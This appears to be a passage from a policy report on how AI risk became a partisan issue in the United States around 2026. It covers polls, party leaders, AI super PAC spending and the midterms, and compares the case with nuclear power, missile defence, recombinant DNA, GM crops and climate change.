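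Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had taken a milder position on television the day before the posts. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that he rejected an emergency moratorium and argued, as Sacks had, that the companies could slow down without Congress. But he also said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the companies to meet as soon as possible to agree on an approach to safety, which would be unnecessary if the risk were a hoax. Stan counts both Vance and Johnson as backing Trump, and a voter who noticed only their support for him would have seen a clearer party line than their arguments justified.

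### Divisions within the parties

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed on what to do. Basu reports that former President Barack Obama was privately pressing the party to make AI a top priority. Proposals ranged from a Senate investigation committee to a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Democratic Representative Greg Casar supported the ban.

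Other Democrats were closer to the industry. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support from the pro-industry network, said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, still called for federal "guardrails" and said AI could "destroy our kids". Industry support therefore does not reliably indicate what a Democrat will say about risk, and it may be no better an indicator of how they will vote.

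Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who remains loyal to him, spoke at the same conference as Sanders and made a similar case for slowing down. He complained that accelerationists treated anyone who disagreed as a supporter of China. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's letter had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Rogers is a particularly useful case for the theory of elite cues because he took his cue from a company executive whom his own party's leader was attacking.

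These men are part of a wider argument on the right. The American Conservative counts Hawley and the governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox among the sceptics, who worry about workers, families and the power of a small elite. Many of them draw on Christian social thought, including a recent papal encyclical on technology, and remember how quickly globalisation closed factories. The enthusiasts, such as Sacks and Andreessen, are the smallest camp but have money and access to the White House. They see a race with China and want preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. The large group of Republicans in between usually sides with the enthusiasts but offers minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for power.

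Kahan's two scales fit this split on the right better than a single left-right scale does. The enthusiasts are individualists who see regulation as a threat to enterprise, while many sceptics want to protect an inherited moral order and the communities that depend on it. Nobody in these sources has measured the two camps on Kahan's scales, so the fit is only suggestive, but it would explain why a message about economic greatness appeals to part of the right and irritates another part.

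Even close observers disagree about which side some groups are on. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to six factions in AI politics, lists Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative ally of the pro-industry side. But *The American Conservative* describes the group as socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers comparing unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. The group spent about $1 million supporting Rogers, who had called for a slowdown.

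### Whether Trump's statements moved opinion

In Pew's surveys, the gap between the parties had closed by June 2025, and by June 2026 Democrats were the more worried party. Trump's posts cannot have caused this reversal, because they came three months later.

Other polls place the shift before September. In November 2025, according to Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to call AI good for society, daily life and their jobs. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

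Earlier cues from Trump could have contributed. According to Basu, Trump governed from his first day back in office on the principle of building faster, regulating less and beating China. In February 2026, Trump told NBC News that people had made the same gloomy predictions about the internet and robots, and that "if you’re smart" you end up "doing great".

These cues fit the timing of the Democratic change better than the Republican one. Republican concern fell by 10 points between 2023 and 2026, but 4 points of that fall had occurred by the 2024 survey, before Trump returned to office. Democratic concern rose by 10 points, all after that survey. If his cues caused the reversal, they worked more by alarming Democrats than by reassuring Republicans. Pew's figures cannot separate the effect of his statements from the effects of other changes after the 2024 election, such as the technology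 industry's closeness to the new administration.

Anthropic provides a small additional test of the cue account. Earlier in 2026, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In the Harris poll, Anthropic's reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties, while the reputations of other AI firms had improved among Republicans relative to Democrats. This fits the cue account if Trump's hostility cancelled out a general Republican warming to AI companies. But the poll had not included Anthropic before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, and many respondents may not have heard of the order.

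The September posts may still have widened the gap. They did not persuade the country as a whole, since two-thirds of voters in NBC's November exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. To find out whether the posts changed Republicans' views, researchers would need to have surveyed the same people before and after.

### Who spent money on the midterms

Two networks did most of the political spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, but Sledge notes that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. Each network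 has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, and people who made their money in AI are prominent in both networks.

Published totals differ by tens of millions of dollars. The table compares the figures from Gage, NDTV Profit and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

| Source | Pro-industry | Pro-regulation | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
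| Gage | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Independent expenditures in federal filings up to 6 November |
| NDTV Profit | at least $54 million | more than $63 million | Spending by Leading the Future and by Public First |
| Stan | $79 million for both sides together | | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |

An independent expenditure is money spent openly urging people to vote for or against a candidate, without coordinating with a campaign. The larger totals probably also include other costs, such as staff, research and advertisements about issues. NDTV Profit attributes the $63 million figure to Public First itself, which had an interest in looking powerful. Gage's pro-regulation figure also includes groups outside Public First's network, so the gap between that network's filings and its own total is larger than the table suggests. Timing also contributes to the differences,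 because the final reports were not due until 3 December. For the South Carolina Senate race alone, figures for pro-industry spending range from $3.2 million in the filings to $4.8 million in press reports.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second despite the larger spending on his side, so money alone cannot explain the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's loss was not a defeat for that cause.

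Leading the Future lost support because of the victory. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman withdrew from a second planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Both networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

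### Why the results are not a verdict on AI

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit reported, with two races still undecided. Public First won 10 of 17 races (59%). These rates are weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races Gage identifies.

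Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, claimed that every politician they opposed lost. Gage counts 11 defeats out of 11, but both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so only ten people lost. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' spending from that of the swing to the Democrats.

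Public First backed candidates of both parties for the same reason, but its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which shows how strong the swing was. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First. If voters had mainly been choosing safety over speed, Singer and Public First's other Republicans should have done better.

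The economy is a more likely explanation for the Democratic victory. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was "clearly a referendum" on Trump, with voters unhappy about prices, tariffs, immigration enforcement and military action against Iran. AI may have added to this discontent. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some of these opponents might have preferred a Democratic candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

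Exit polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Gage describes the same 56% as referring to AI and data centres together. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that only 1% of voters said AI had driven their decision. The results are compatible if NBC's respondents could rate several issues as important while Buchanan's had to name the main one. Many people evidently cared about data centres, but more about something else. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted Republican.

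The local ballot measures on data centres are better evidence of what people thought, because voters did not have to choose between parties. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, told a Newsweek webinar that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that passed restrictions. But people may vote against a data centre for reasons other than fear of AI. When people were asked in the August survey to explain their views of data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the companies that make it.

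## How nuclear technology, missile defence and genetic engineering were politicised

The president set a party line on AI risk in 2026, only months after a time when neither party had a clear one. Earlier disputes over technology in the United States developed differently. Americans fought bitterly over radioactive fallout, laboratory work on genes and genetically modified food without dividing much by party. Nuclear power became a partisan issue about two decades after the first commercial reactor opened, while President Reagan's missile defence plan was partisan almost from the day he announced it.

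The table compares five disputes. It includes Europe's rules on crops because they differ so much from the American ones.

| Dispute | Who raised the alarm | Who held the technology | Did experts agree? | Did the US parties divide? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from bomb tests, 1950s to 1963 | Scientists outside government | The government | No | Briefly, in 1956 | A treaty allowing only underground tests |
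| Nuclear reactors, from the 1960s | Environmentalists and dissenting scientists | Power companies, under a federal agency | Mostly, in favour | Yes, from the late 1970s | A separate safety regulator and strict emission limits |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, from 1983 | Physicists | The government | Mostly, against a full shield | Yes, almost at once | Smaller budgets, but no new rules |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1973 | The researchers themselves | Universities | At first, on the need for caution | No | Federal guidelines for research |
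| Genetically modified crops, from the 1990s | Environmental and consumer groups | Seed companies | Mostly, that approved crops are safe to eat | No | Strict rules in Europe, light ones in the US |

### The bomb and its fallout

The public had almost no chance to debate the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. Most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing its purpose, and most Americans first heard of atomic bombs when one destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

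By 1943, according to the historian Spencer Weart, some scientists on the project were planning to tell the public after the war about the dangers of atomic warfare and the promise of atomic energy. A few leading scientists advised the government privately, including on whether to use the first bombs on cities. Weart calls the nuclear question "born political", and it involved power from the start. But politicians could not openly contest a project they did not know about, so the public politics began only after the war. The scientists then gave speeches, wrote articles and taught classes on atomic science for members of Congress. They failed to secure international control of the bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear work under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

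The biggest public fight of the early decades was over testing nuclear weapons. Bombs exploded in the open air throw radioactive material high into the atmosphere, and winds carry this fallout around the world. The chemist Linus Pauling argued that even a small dose, spread across the world's population, would cause millions of cancers and birth defects. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, insisted that the harm at such low doses was negligible.

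Scientists disagreed about the effects of radiation doses too low to study directly. If fallout gave each of the three billion people then alive an extra cancer risk of one in 100,000, it would cause about 30,000 cases. But if the body can repair all the damage below some threshold, there might be none. Nobody could settle the question by counting patients, because 30,000 extra cancers would be impossible to pick out among the many millions that occur anyway. Weart notes that scientists have still not settled it definitively.

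Each side's view of radiation was tied to its view of the Cold War. Pauling wanted to slow the development of weapons, while Teller wanted to improve them as a deterrent. The left came to despise Teller's side as tools of militarists, and the right came to despise Pauling's side as dupes of the Communists.

The parties did not split in the same way. In the 1956 presidential campaign the Democrat Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen-bomb tests, and Republicans attacked him for it. Two years later President Eisenhower, the Republican who had beaten him, suspended American tests. In September 1963 the Senate voted on a treaty banning all tests except those underground. Of the senators who voted, 55 of 66 Democrats (83%) and 25 of 33 Republicans (76%) supported it. A vote on a finished treaty is weak evidence of public opinion, but it shows that a dispute between left and right did not have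 to divide the two parties.

The treaty also worked without settling the scientific dispute over low doses of radiation, because moving tests underground removed most of the fallout. Weapons development could continue underground, which made the treaty easier for supporters of deterrence to accept, although Teller himself testified against it.

### Reactors before and after Three Mile Island

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and to regulate their safety. These jobs conflicted, because an official who found a serious hazard would damage the industry that the agency was supposed to build up. The commission also ran the bomb tests, so people who distrusted its assurances about fallout had a reason to distrust what it said about reactors.

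Opposition to nuclear reactors surfaced in the 1960s over the effect of their warm waste water on local streams, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*. Critics then drew a broader argument from the dispute over fallout from nuclear tests. Weart recounts that John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two medical physicists who had supported the test ban, applied the reasoning about low doses of radiation to the civilian nuclear industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to oppose missile defences, also began criticising reactor safety.

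In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, with support from both parties. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate energy agency took over the promotion of nuclear power. Governments eventually limited radioactive emissions far more strictly than comparably harmful emissions from other industries, such as coal power.

By then critics had already taken their case outside the agency. *Nuclear Cognition* (De Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022) draws on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones to describe how opponents first publicised doubts among a minority of experts, then press coverage grew and became more negative, Congress and the courts got involved, and public opinion changed last. Baumgartner and Jones explain this by arguing that people who are losing a policy debate normally look for a more favourable place to hold it. This account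 suits De Kirby and Nordhaus, who want more nuclear power, because it suggests that the public got its opposition from others, but it does fit the timing of the polls.

In 1976 Californians voted about two to one against an initiative that would have placed tight conditions on nuclear plants. Hensler and Hensler, in *Evaluating nuclear power*, found that opponents based their view mainly on beliefs about the risks, especially that radioactive waste would harm future generations. Opposition did not appear to be part of a strong ideology covering other issues, and it had no strong links to social background. In *Science policy by referendum* (1981) they added that most respondents knew very little about nuclear plants, and that knowledge was almost unrelated to whether they approved.

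Democratic leaders were not telling their voters to oppose nuclear power either. Jimmy Carter, the party's 1976 presidential candidate, said in a debate that he would "not cut out atomic power altogether", according to Atomic Insights' *Quotes from 1976 presidential debates*.

In March 1979, a valve in the cooling system at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then failed to close. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* explains that the operators mistook the resulting loss of water for a leak they already knew about, and the reactor partly melted down. IEEE Spectrum describes the accident as the point when public support stopped being well above half. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points in Harris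 polls before the accident. The lead fell to 1 point shortly afterwards, recovered to 19 by August, became a deficit twice in the autumn, and stood at 12 in January 1980.

Some of the shift against nuclear power came before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, five months before it, Harris found for the first time that a strong majority, 56% to 35%, opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community. The share who thought plants were very or somewhat safe rose from 64% in that poll to 67% in the week after the accident. These answers depended heavily on wording. Pollsters could move opposition to new plants by 40 points by changing how firmly they assured respondents that the plants would be safe.

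Resources for the Future also saw signs of polarisation, because the share of people who were neutral about the antinuclear movement fell by 9 points in a year. However, sympathy for the movement rose by only 4 points and hostility by half a point, which together account for only half of that fall. The review covers more than forty polls but gives no results by party, which suggests that party did not yet seem the obvious way to divide the public.

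De Kirby and Nordhaus write that Americans supported nuclear power across party lines for roughly two decades after the first commercial reactor opened in 1957, and that supporters and opponents then increasingly divided by ideology and party. Party leaders sent uneven signals. Carter told Congress in January 1980 that he still wanted to resume licensing new plants promptly once safety reforms were in place, according to a congressional hearing record. But environmental leaders close to his party criticised nuclear power as part of a broader attack on corporate and military power. Reagan, his Republican successor, raised nuclear funding by nearly 40% while cutting funding for solar and energy conservation by two-thirds. The Democratic platform contained nothing positive about nuclear energy between 1972 and 2020, according to Slashdot's *After 48 Years, Democrats Endorse Nuclear Energy In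 Platform*.

The table shows public opinion after this sorting, based on recent surveys that include Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*.

| Year | Question | Source | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Expand nuclear power | De Kirby and Nordhaus | 53% | 39% | 14 |
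| 2019 | Favour using nuclear energy | Gallup | 65% | 42% | 23 |
| 2022 | Favour using nuclear energy | Gallup | 60% | 39% | 21 |
| 2025 | Favour using nuclear energy | Gallup | 74% | 46% | 28 |
| 2025 | Build more nuclear plants | Pew Research Center | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| 2026 | Put more emphasis on nuclear power | Gallup | 52% | 42% | 10 |

The 21-point gap in 2022 was close to Gallup's average for the previous two decades, so this moderate division has been stable. In Pew's 2025 survey, the partisan gap on nuclear power was smaller than the gap for any other energy source, including coal mining (50 points) and offshore drilling (52). Men and women differed much more than the parties did, with 74% of men and 44% of women in favour of more plants. The parties also differed less when Gallup asked about building a nuclear plant in people's own area, which 44% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats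 favoured.

The partisan gap in public support for nuclear power has outlasted the disagreement among political leaders. By 2025, politicians of both parties in Congress supported expanding nuclear power. Public support had risen since 2020 by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap had barely changed.

The relationship between knowledge and opinion also seems to have changed. Hensler and Hensler found almost no connection between them in 1976. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite a later study in which people with more scientific knowledge and better quantitative skills were more divided by ideology than other people. The two studies measured different things, but sorting should produce this pattern, since well-informed people are the most likely to know which opinion their side holds.

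Cohen and Lichter report in *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak* that most scientific experts continued to support nuclear power as the public turned against it. The size of that majority depends on who counts as an expert. Nuclear specialists see less risk than other scientists do, physical scientists less than life scientists, and people at federal and private laboratories less than people at universities. These differences probably arise partly because those closest to the technology understand it best, and partly because people who trust it are more likely to make a career of it.

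More research would not necessarily have produced agreement. In 1972 the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "trans-science" for questions that people can state in scientific terms but that science cannot answer, such as the odds of a very rare accident. The New Atlantis gives the later example of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, for which estimates of the death toll run from 200 to 985,000, largely because analysts disagree about which deaths to count. This range lets people choose an estimate that fits their political views.

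### A shield against missiles

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. His government called it the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and critics called it Star Wars. Some scientists warned that it would not work or would make war more likely.

The parties soon divided over the plan. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, campaigned against it. Democrats in Congress led efforts to cut its budget and hold the government to a strict reading of the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defences, while most Republicans backed the president. Earlier presidents of both parties had supported missile defence. Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, proposed a smaller system in 1967, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, replaced it with his own. Scientists fought those plans too, and Weart recounts that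 Nixon disbanded the President's science advisory committee after some members publicly opposed him on missile defence and other priorities.

By May 1986, 3,700 university faculty and 2,800 graduate students had pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), according to *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* in Physics Today. The pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society, called SDI "a program of dubious scientific validity" and said that taking part would lend it legitimacy. An organiser told the Los Angeles Times that 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*).

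Petitions attract people who already agree with them, so the Union of Concerned Scientists paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society. The union opposed SDI, so its poll calls for some caution, but random selection makes the result much harder to slant. The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%. They opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research by 77% to 21%. Two-thirds thought it unlikely that SDI could protect the whole population, and 83% thought the Soviet Union could find ways round any system that worked against its existing weapons.

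Partisanship may explain some of the physicists' opposition to SDI, but probably not all of it. Although only 28% called themselves Republicans, 47% approved of Reagan's performance in general, and more approved than disapproved of other new weapons such as the Stealth bomber. Opposition to SDI was also strongest among those who said they knew most about it.

A separate poll of the National Academy of Sciences had a far more one-sided result, but it is much weaker evidence. William Shurcliff, a retired physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members living in the United States and told them in his first sentence that he considered SDI "doomed to failure". Of the 530 who replied, 461 were against the programme and 20 were for it. Members who disagreed with Shurcliff had little reason to reply. Even so, the 461 opponents were 31% of everyone he wrote to, so opposition in the academy was substantial.

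The public was more hopeful. In a CBS News/New York Times poll of January 1985, 62% thought such a system could work. Many people may have had a perfect shield in mind, which the programme's officials denied was their aim. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to its director, complained that physicists kept attacking a "perfect defense" when the government wanted a better way to deter war. That aim was a considerable retreat from Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, but Worden's complaint was fair against some critics. A plurality of the physicists in the random poll did think a system could probably protect hardened targets such as missile silos. Training in physics could not settle the strategic question of whether partial protection would steady the two superpowers or provoke an arms race.

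Some opponents openly opposed SDI on strategic grounds. The physicist John Kogut wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the overriding reason for the boycott was that SDI would raise the chance of nuclear war. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, was also deeply concerned about the programme's goals, but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues who wanted to work on it. The government applied pressure too. Donald Hicks, an under-secretary of defence, told senators he was not keen to fund researchers who spoke out against his department's aims.

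The boycott did little direct damage, since most of the work was not basic research and did not depend on universities. Congress gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, and the Clinton administration replaced its office with a more modest one in 1993. The parties then became less divided as the programme's goal narrowed. In 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a policy of defending the country against a limited missile attack.

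### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy the result. The scientists who used the technology raised the alarm themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The usual laboratory host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might have been able to spread among people. Researchers appear to have observed the moratorium, although no law required them to.

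In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace a voluntary moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The precautions included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this scheme in June 1976. Universities that broke them risked losing their grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies.

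The meeting's organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. This narrow agenda made it possible to agree in a few days, because biologists could at least estimate risks such as a bacterium surviving in a drain. Critics objected that scientists had chosen the questions they were best placed to answer, and had excluded the public from deciding whether the work should happen at all.

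That objection reached local politics as the guidelines came out. Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately hazardous experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held crowded public hearings where he demanded to know what might escape, and the council asked for a three-month halt. Biologists argued on both sides, and the critics included George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard. The quarrel was about whether a university could decide on a risk that its neighbours would share, and party had little to do with it in overwhelmingly Democratic Cambridge.

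The council then appointed a review board of ordinary residents, who heard evidence from both sides for several months. Early in 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council wrote this recommendation into law. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA that year, but none passed. NIH began to relax its guidelines soon afterwards.

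The Cambridge board, often cited as a success for public deliberation, deserves some of the credit, but the evidence also helped. Researchers tested how well laboratory strains survived in the gut, and the results were reassuring. Nobody traced an outbreak of disease to the work. The technique also soon looked likely to produce medicines, starting with human insulin. People who had feared an epidemic in 1976 could see within a few years that none had come, whereas people who feared cancers from fallout had no similar way to check.

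### Genetically modified crops

Companies began selling genetically modified (GM) crops widely in the mid-1990s, mostly maize, soya and cotton that could survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. Large seed companies such as Monsanto owned the technology, and environmental and consumer groups warned that it could be dangerous. Most scientific bodies came to consider the approved crops safe to eat. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that they were worse for human health than conventional crops.

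American regulators treated genetically modified (GM) foods much like any others. Under a 1992 policy, a GM food needed no special approval or label if it did not differ materially from the ordinary version. European governments regulated the method of production. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and then required approval, tracing and labelling. Since 2015 it has let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory.

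One common explanation is that Europeans had just lost faith in their food regulators. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease was safe, but in March 1996 they announced a probable link to a fatal brain disease in humans. Shipments of American GM soya reached Europe that autumn. This timing probably mattered, but a difference in public alarm cannot be the whole explanation, because Americans were alarmed too. In Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food*, 57% of American adults said GM foods were generally unsafe to eat and 37% said they were safe. Two-thirds thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects.

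Pew found no statistically significant difference between Republicans and Democrats, or between ideological groups, in opinions on whether GM foods are safe. It did find differences by sex (47% of men and 28% of women said the foods were safe) and by knowledge of science (48% of people who knew more and 26% of those who knew less). In the same survey, 39% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats said food from crops grown with pesticides was safe. This makes the result on GM foods more convincing, because it shows that the survey could detect a party gap on a closely related subject.

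Later surveys found much the same. In 2016, 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought GM foods were less healthy, according to HuffPost. The Los Angeles Times reported the same research under the headline *Here's something Americans disagree about that has nothing to do with partisan politics*. Views became more negative between 2016 and 2018, and by October 2019, 51% of all adults thought the foods were worse for health, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy, 59% know very little* (2020).

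In 2016 Congress required food companies to disclose GM ingredients, with votes from both parties. A majority of the public had distrusted these foods for years. The law preempted a stricter labelling law in Vermont, and many food companies preferred it to Vermont's.

### Why some conflicts divide the parties

The fierceness of a dispute over a technology does not seem to determine whether political parties divide over it. Eminent scientists accused one another of treachery and recklessness over fallout and gene splicing, but neither dispute led to a lasting party division. A division can also develop late, as it did over nuclear power, which had by then been in commercial use for about two decades.

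Weart suggests that nuclear risk divided left from right once government policy came into question, because people with different ideologies naturally disagree about regulating an important industry. GM crops don't fit that explanation well. They belonged to an important industry, and European governments showed that strict regulation was possible, yet American opinion did not divide by party. GM crops, like nanotechnology, also don't fit cultural cognition well. On that theory, people who distrust corporations should have been much more hostile to Monsanto's seeds than people who admire private enterprise, which should have produced a gap between liberals and conservatives.

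Cues from political leaders explain the contrast better. A president championed missile defence, and his opponents campaigned against it. No national leader of either party took up GM crops in the same way, perhaps because farm states elect Democrats as well as Republicans. But this explanation doesn't show why the leaders themselves divided. It also fits nuclear power less well, because the clearest early cues came from activists, while a Democratic president was still asking for more plants.

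Five old disputes can be picked to support a favourite lesson, and these five are famous because people fought over them. They can show that certain outcomes are possible, but not how often they happen. Missile defence fits badly with the idea that fierce conflict can stay out of party politics, since the scientific and party fights over it began almost together. Covid-19 vaccines fit badly with the idea that partisan sorting takes decades. Within months of their arrival, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to have had one. The vaccines also count against a simple version of the elite-cue account, because the Trump administration had paid to speed up their development.

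## Whether AI is following the course of climate change

People who warn that AI risk could become a lasting party issue often have climate change in mind. Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about global warming in 1990, and they now hold almost opposite views of it. AI could be at an early point on the same path. But ozone depletion did not divide the American parties in the same way, even though it was also a global danger that scientists discovered and an industry had reason to deny. Governments agreed on a treaty to address it within 13 years.

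### How climate change divided the parties

A few scientists were warning of dangerous climate change by 1960, according to Weart. They were unsure how large the risk was, and for decades they asked governments only for better research, which gave the parties little to disagree about. In 1983 officials at the Environmental Protection Agency predicted dangerous effects from burning fossil fuels. President Reagan's administration saw their report as a political attack and responded by attacking it. By the late 1980s many leading climate scientists wanted governments to restrict emissions, and the fossil fuel industry launched a publicity campaign to raise doubts about their work.

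The public took longer to divide than politicians did. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, notes that votes in Congress on the environment had always followed party lines. Yet when Gallup asked Americans in 1990 about six environmental problems, including global warming, supporters of the two parties were about equally worried. Guber combined the six answers into a worry scale from 0 to 18. After adjusting for age, education, income, race and sex, she estimated that liberal Democrats scored 1.0 point higher than conservative Republicans in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010.

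The table shows the share of each party who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The later figures come from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011) and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Guber | 46% | 47% | Republicans +1 |
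| 2001 | McCright and Dunlap | 60% | 49% | Democrats +11 |
| 2004 | McCright and Dunlap | 57% | 42% | Democrats +15 |
| 2007 | McCright and Dunlap | 70% | 46% | Democrats +24 |
| 2010 | McCright and Dunlap | 70% | 29% | Democrats +41 |
| 2026 | Gallup | 82% | 28% | Democrats +54 |

The three sources may not treat independents who lean towards a party in the same way, so small differences between them mean little.

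At first, opinion shifted mostly among Democrats. Their share rose by 30 points between 1998 and 2008, while the Republican share fell by 6. The Republican share then dropped from 42% in 2008 to 29% in 2010. In those two years, a Democratic president took office, the House passed a bill to limit emissions, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, gained influence. McCright and Dunlap write that doubt about climate change became a requirement for Republican candidates in 2010.

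The division over policy is just as wide. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question.

The partisan gap over climate change was wider among people with college degrees. In McCright and Dunlap's pooled surveys, 79% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans with a degree said warming had begun, compared with 59% and 40% of those without one. Republicans who said they understood the issue very well were less likely to believe warming had begun (37%) than those who said they understood it less well (44%). People judged their own understanding, so this last result may partly reflect confidence, but it resembles the later pattern on nuclear power.

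### Industry money and party leaders

Many scholars blame industry for the division. According to *Foundations of climate change denial*, fossil fuel companies and other businesses that relied on their products started an organised movement against climate science, and American conservatives soon joined it. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* cites an analysis of 141 books, published between 1972 and 2005, that promoted scepticism about environmental problems, and 130 of them had links to conservative think tanks. McCright and Dunlap argue that these think tanks exploited journalists' habit of presenting both sides to gain far more attention than the scientific merit of their claims deserved.

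The political scientists Merkley and Stecula think voters heard much less climate change denial than the usual account implies. In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), they argue that Republicans became sceptical largely in reaction to Democratic leaders. Their essay for the Breakthrough Institute, *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, reports that climate change deniers appeared in no more than 25% of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. Democratic politicians at times appeared in more than half, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or action. Republican politicians appeared less often, and under George W. Bush fewer than 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science.

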